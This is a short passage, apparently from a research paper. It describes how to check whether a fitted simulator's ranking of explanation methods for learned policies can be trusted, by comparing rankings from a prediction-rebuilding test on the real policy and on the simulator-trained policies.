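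None of these three studies ranked explanations of learned policies. A researcher can test the assumption for a particular real policy by running the prediction-rebuilding test on both that policy and the policies trained in the fitted simulator. If the explanation methods rank differently in the two cases, there is little reason to trust the simulator's ranking of how well they recover the weights. If they rank the same, the simulator's ranking is more credible, though the real policy's weights remain unknown.
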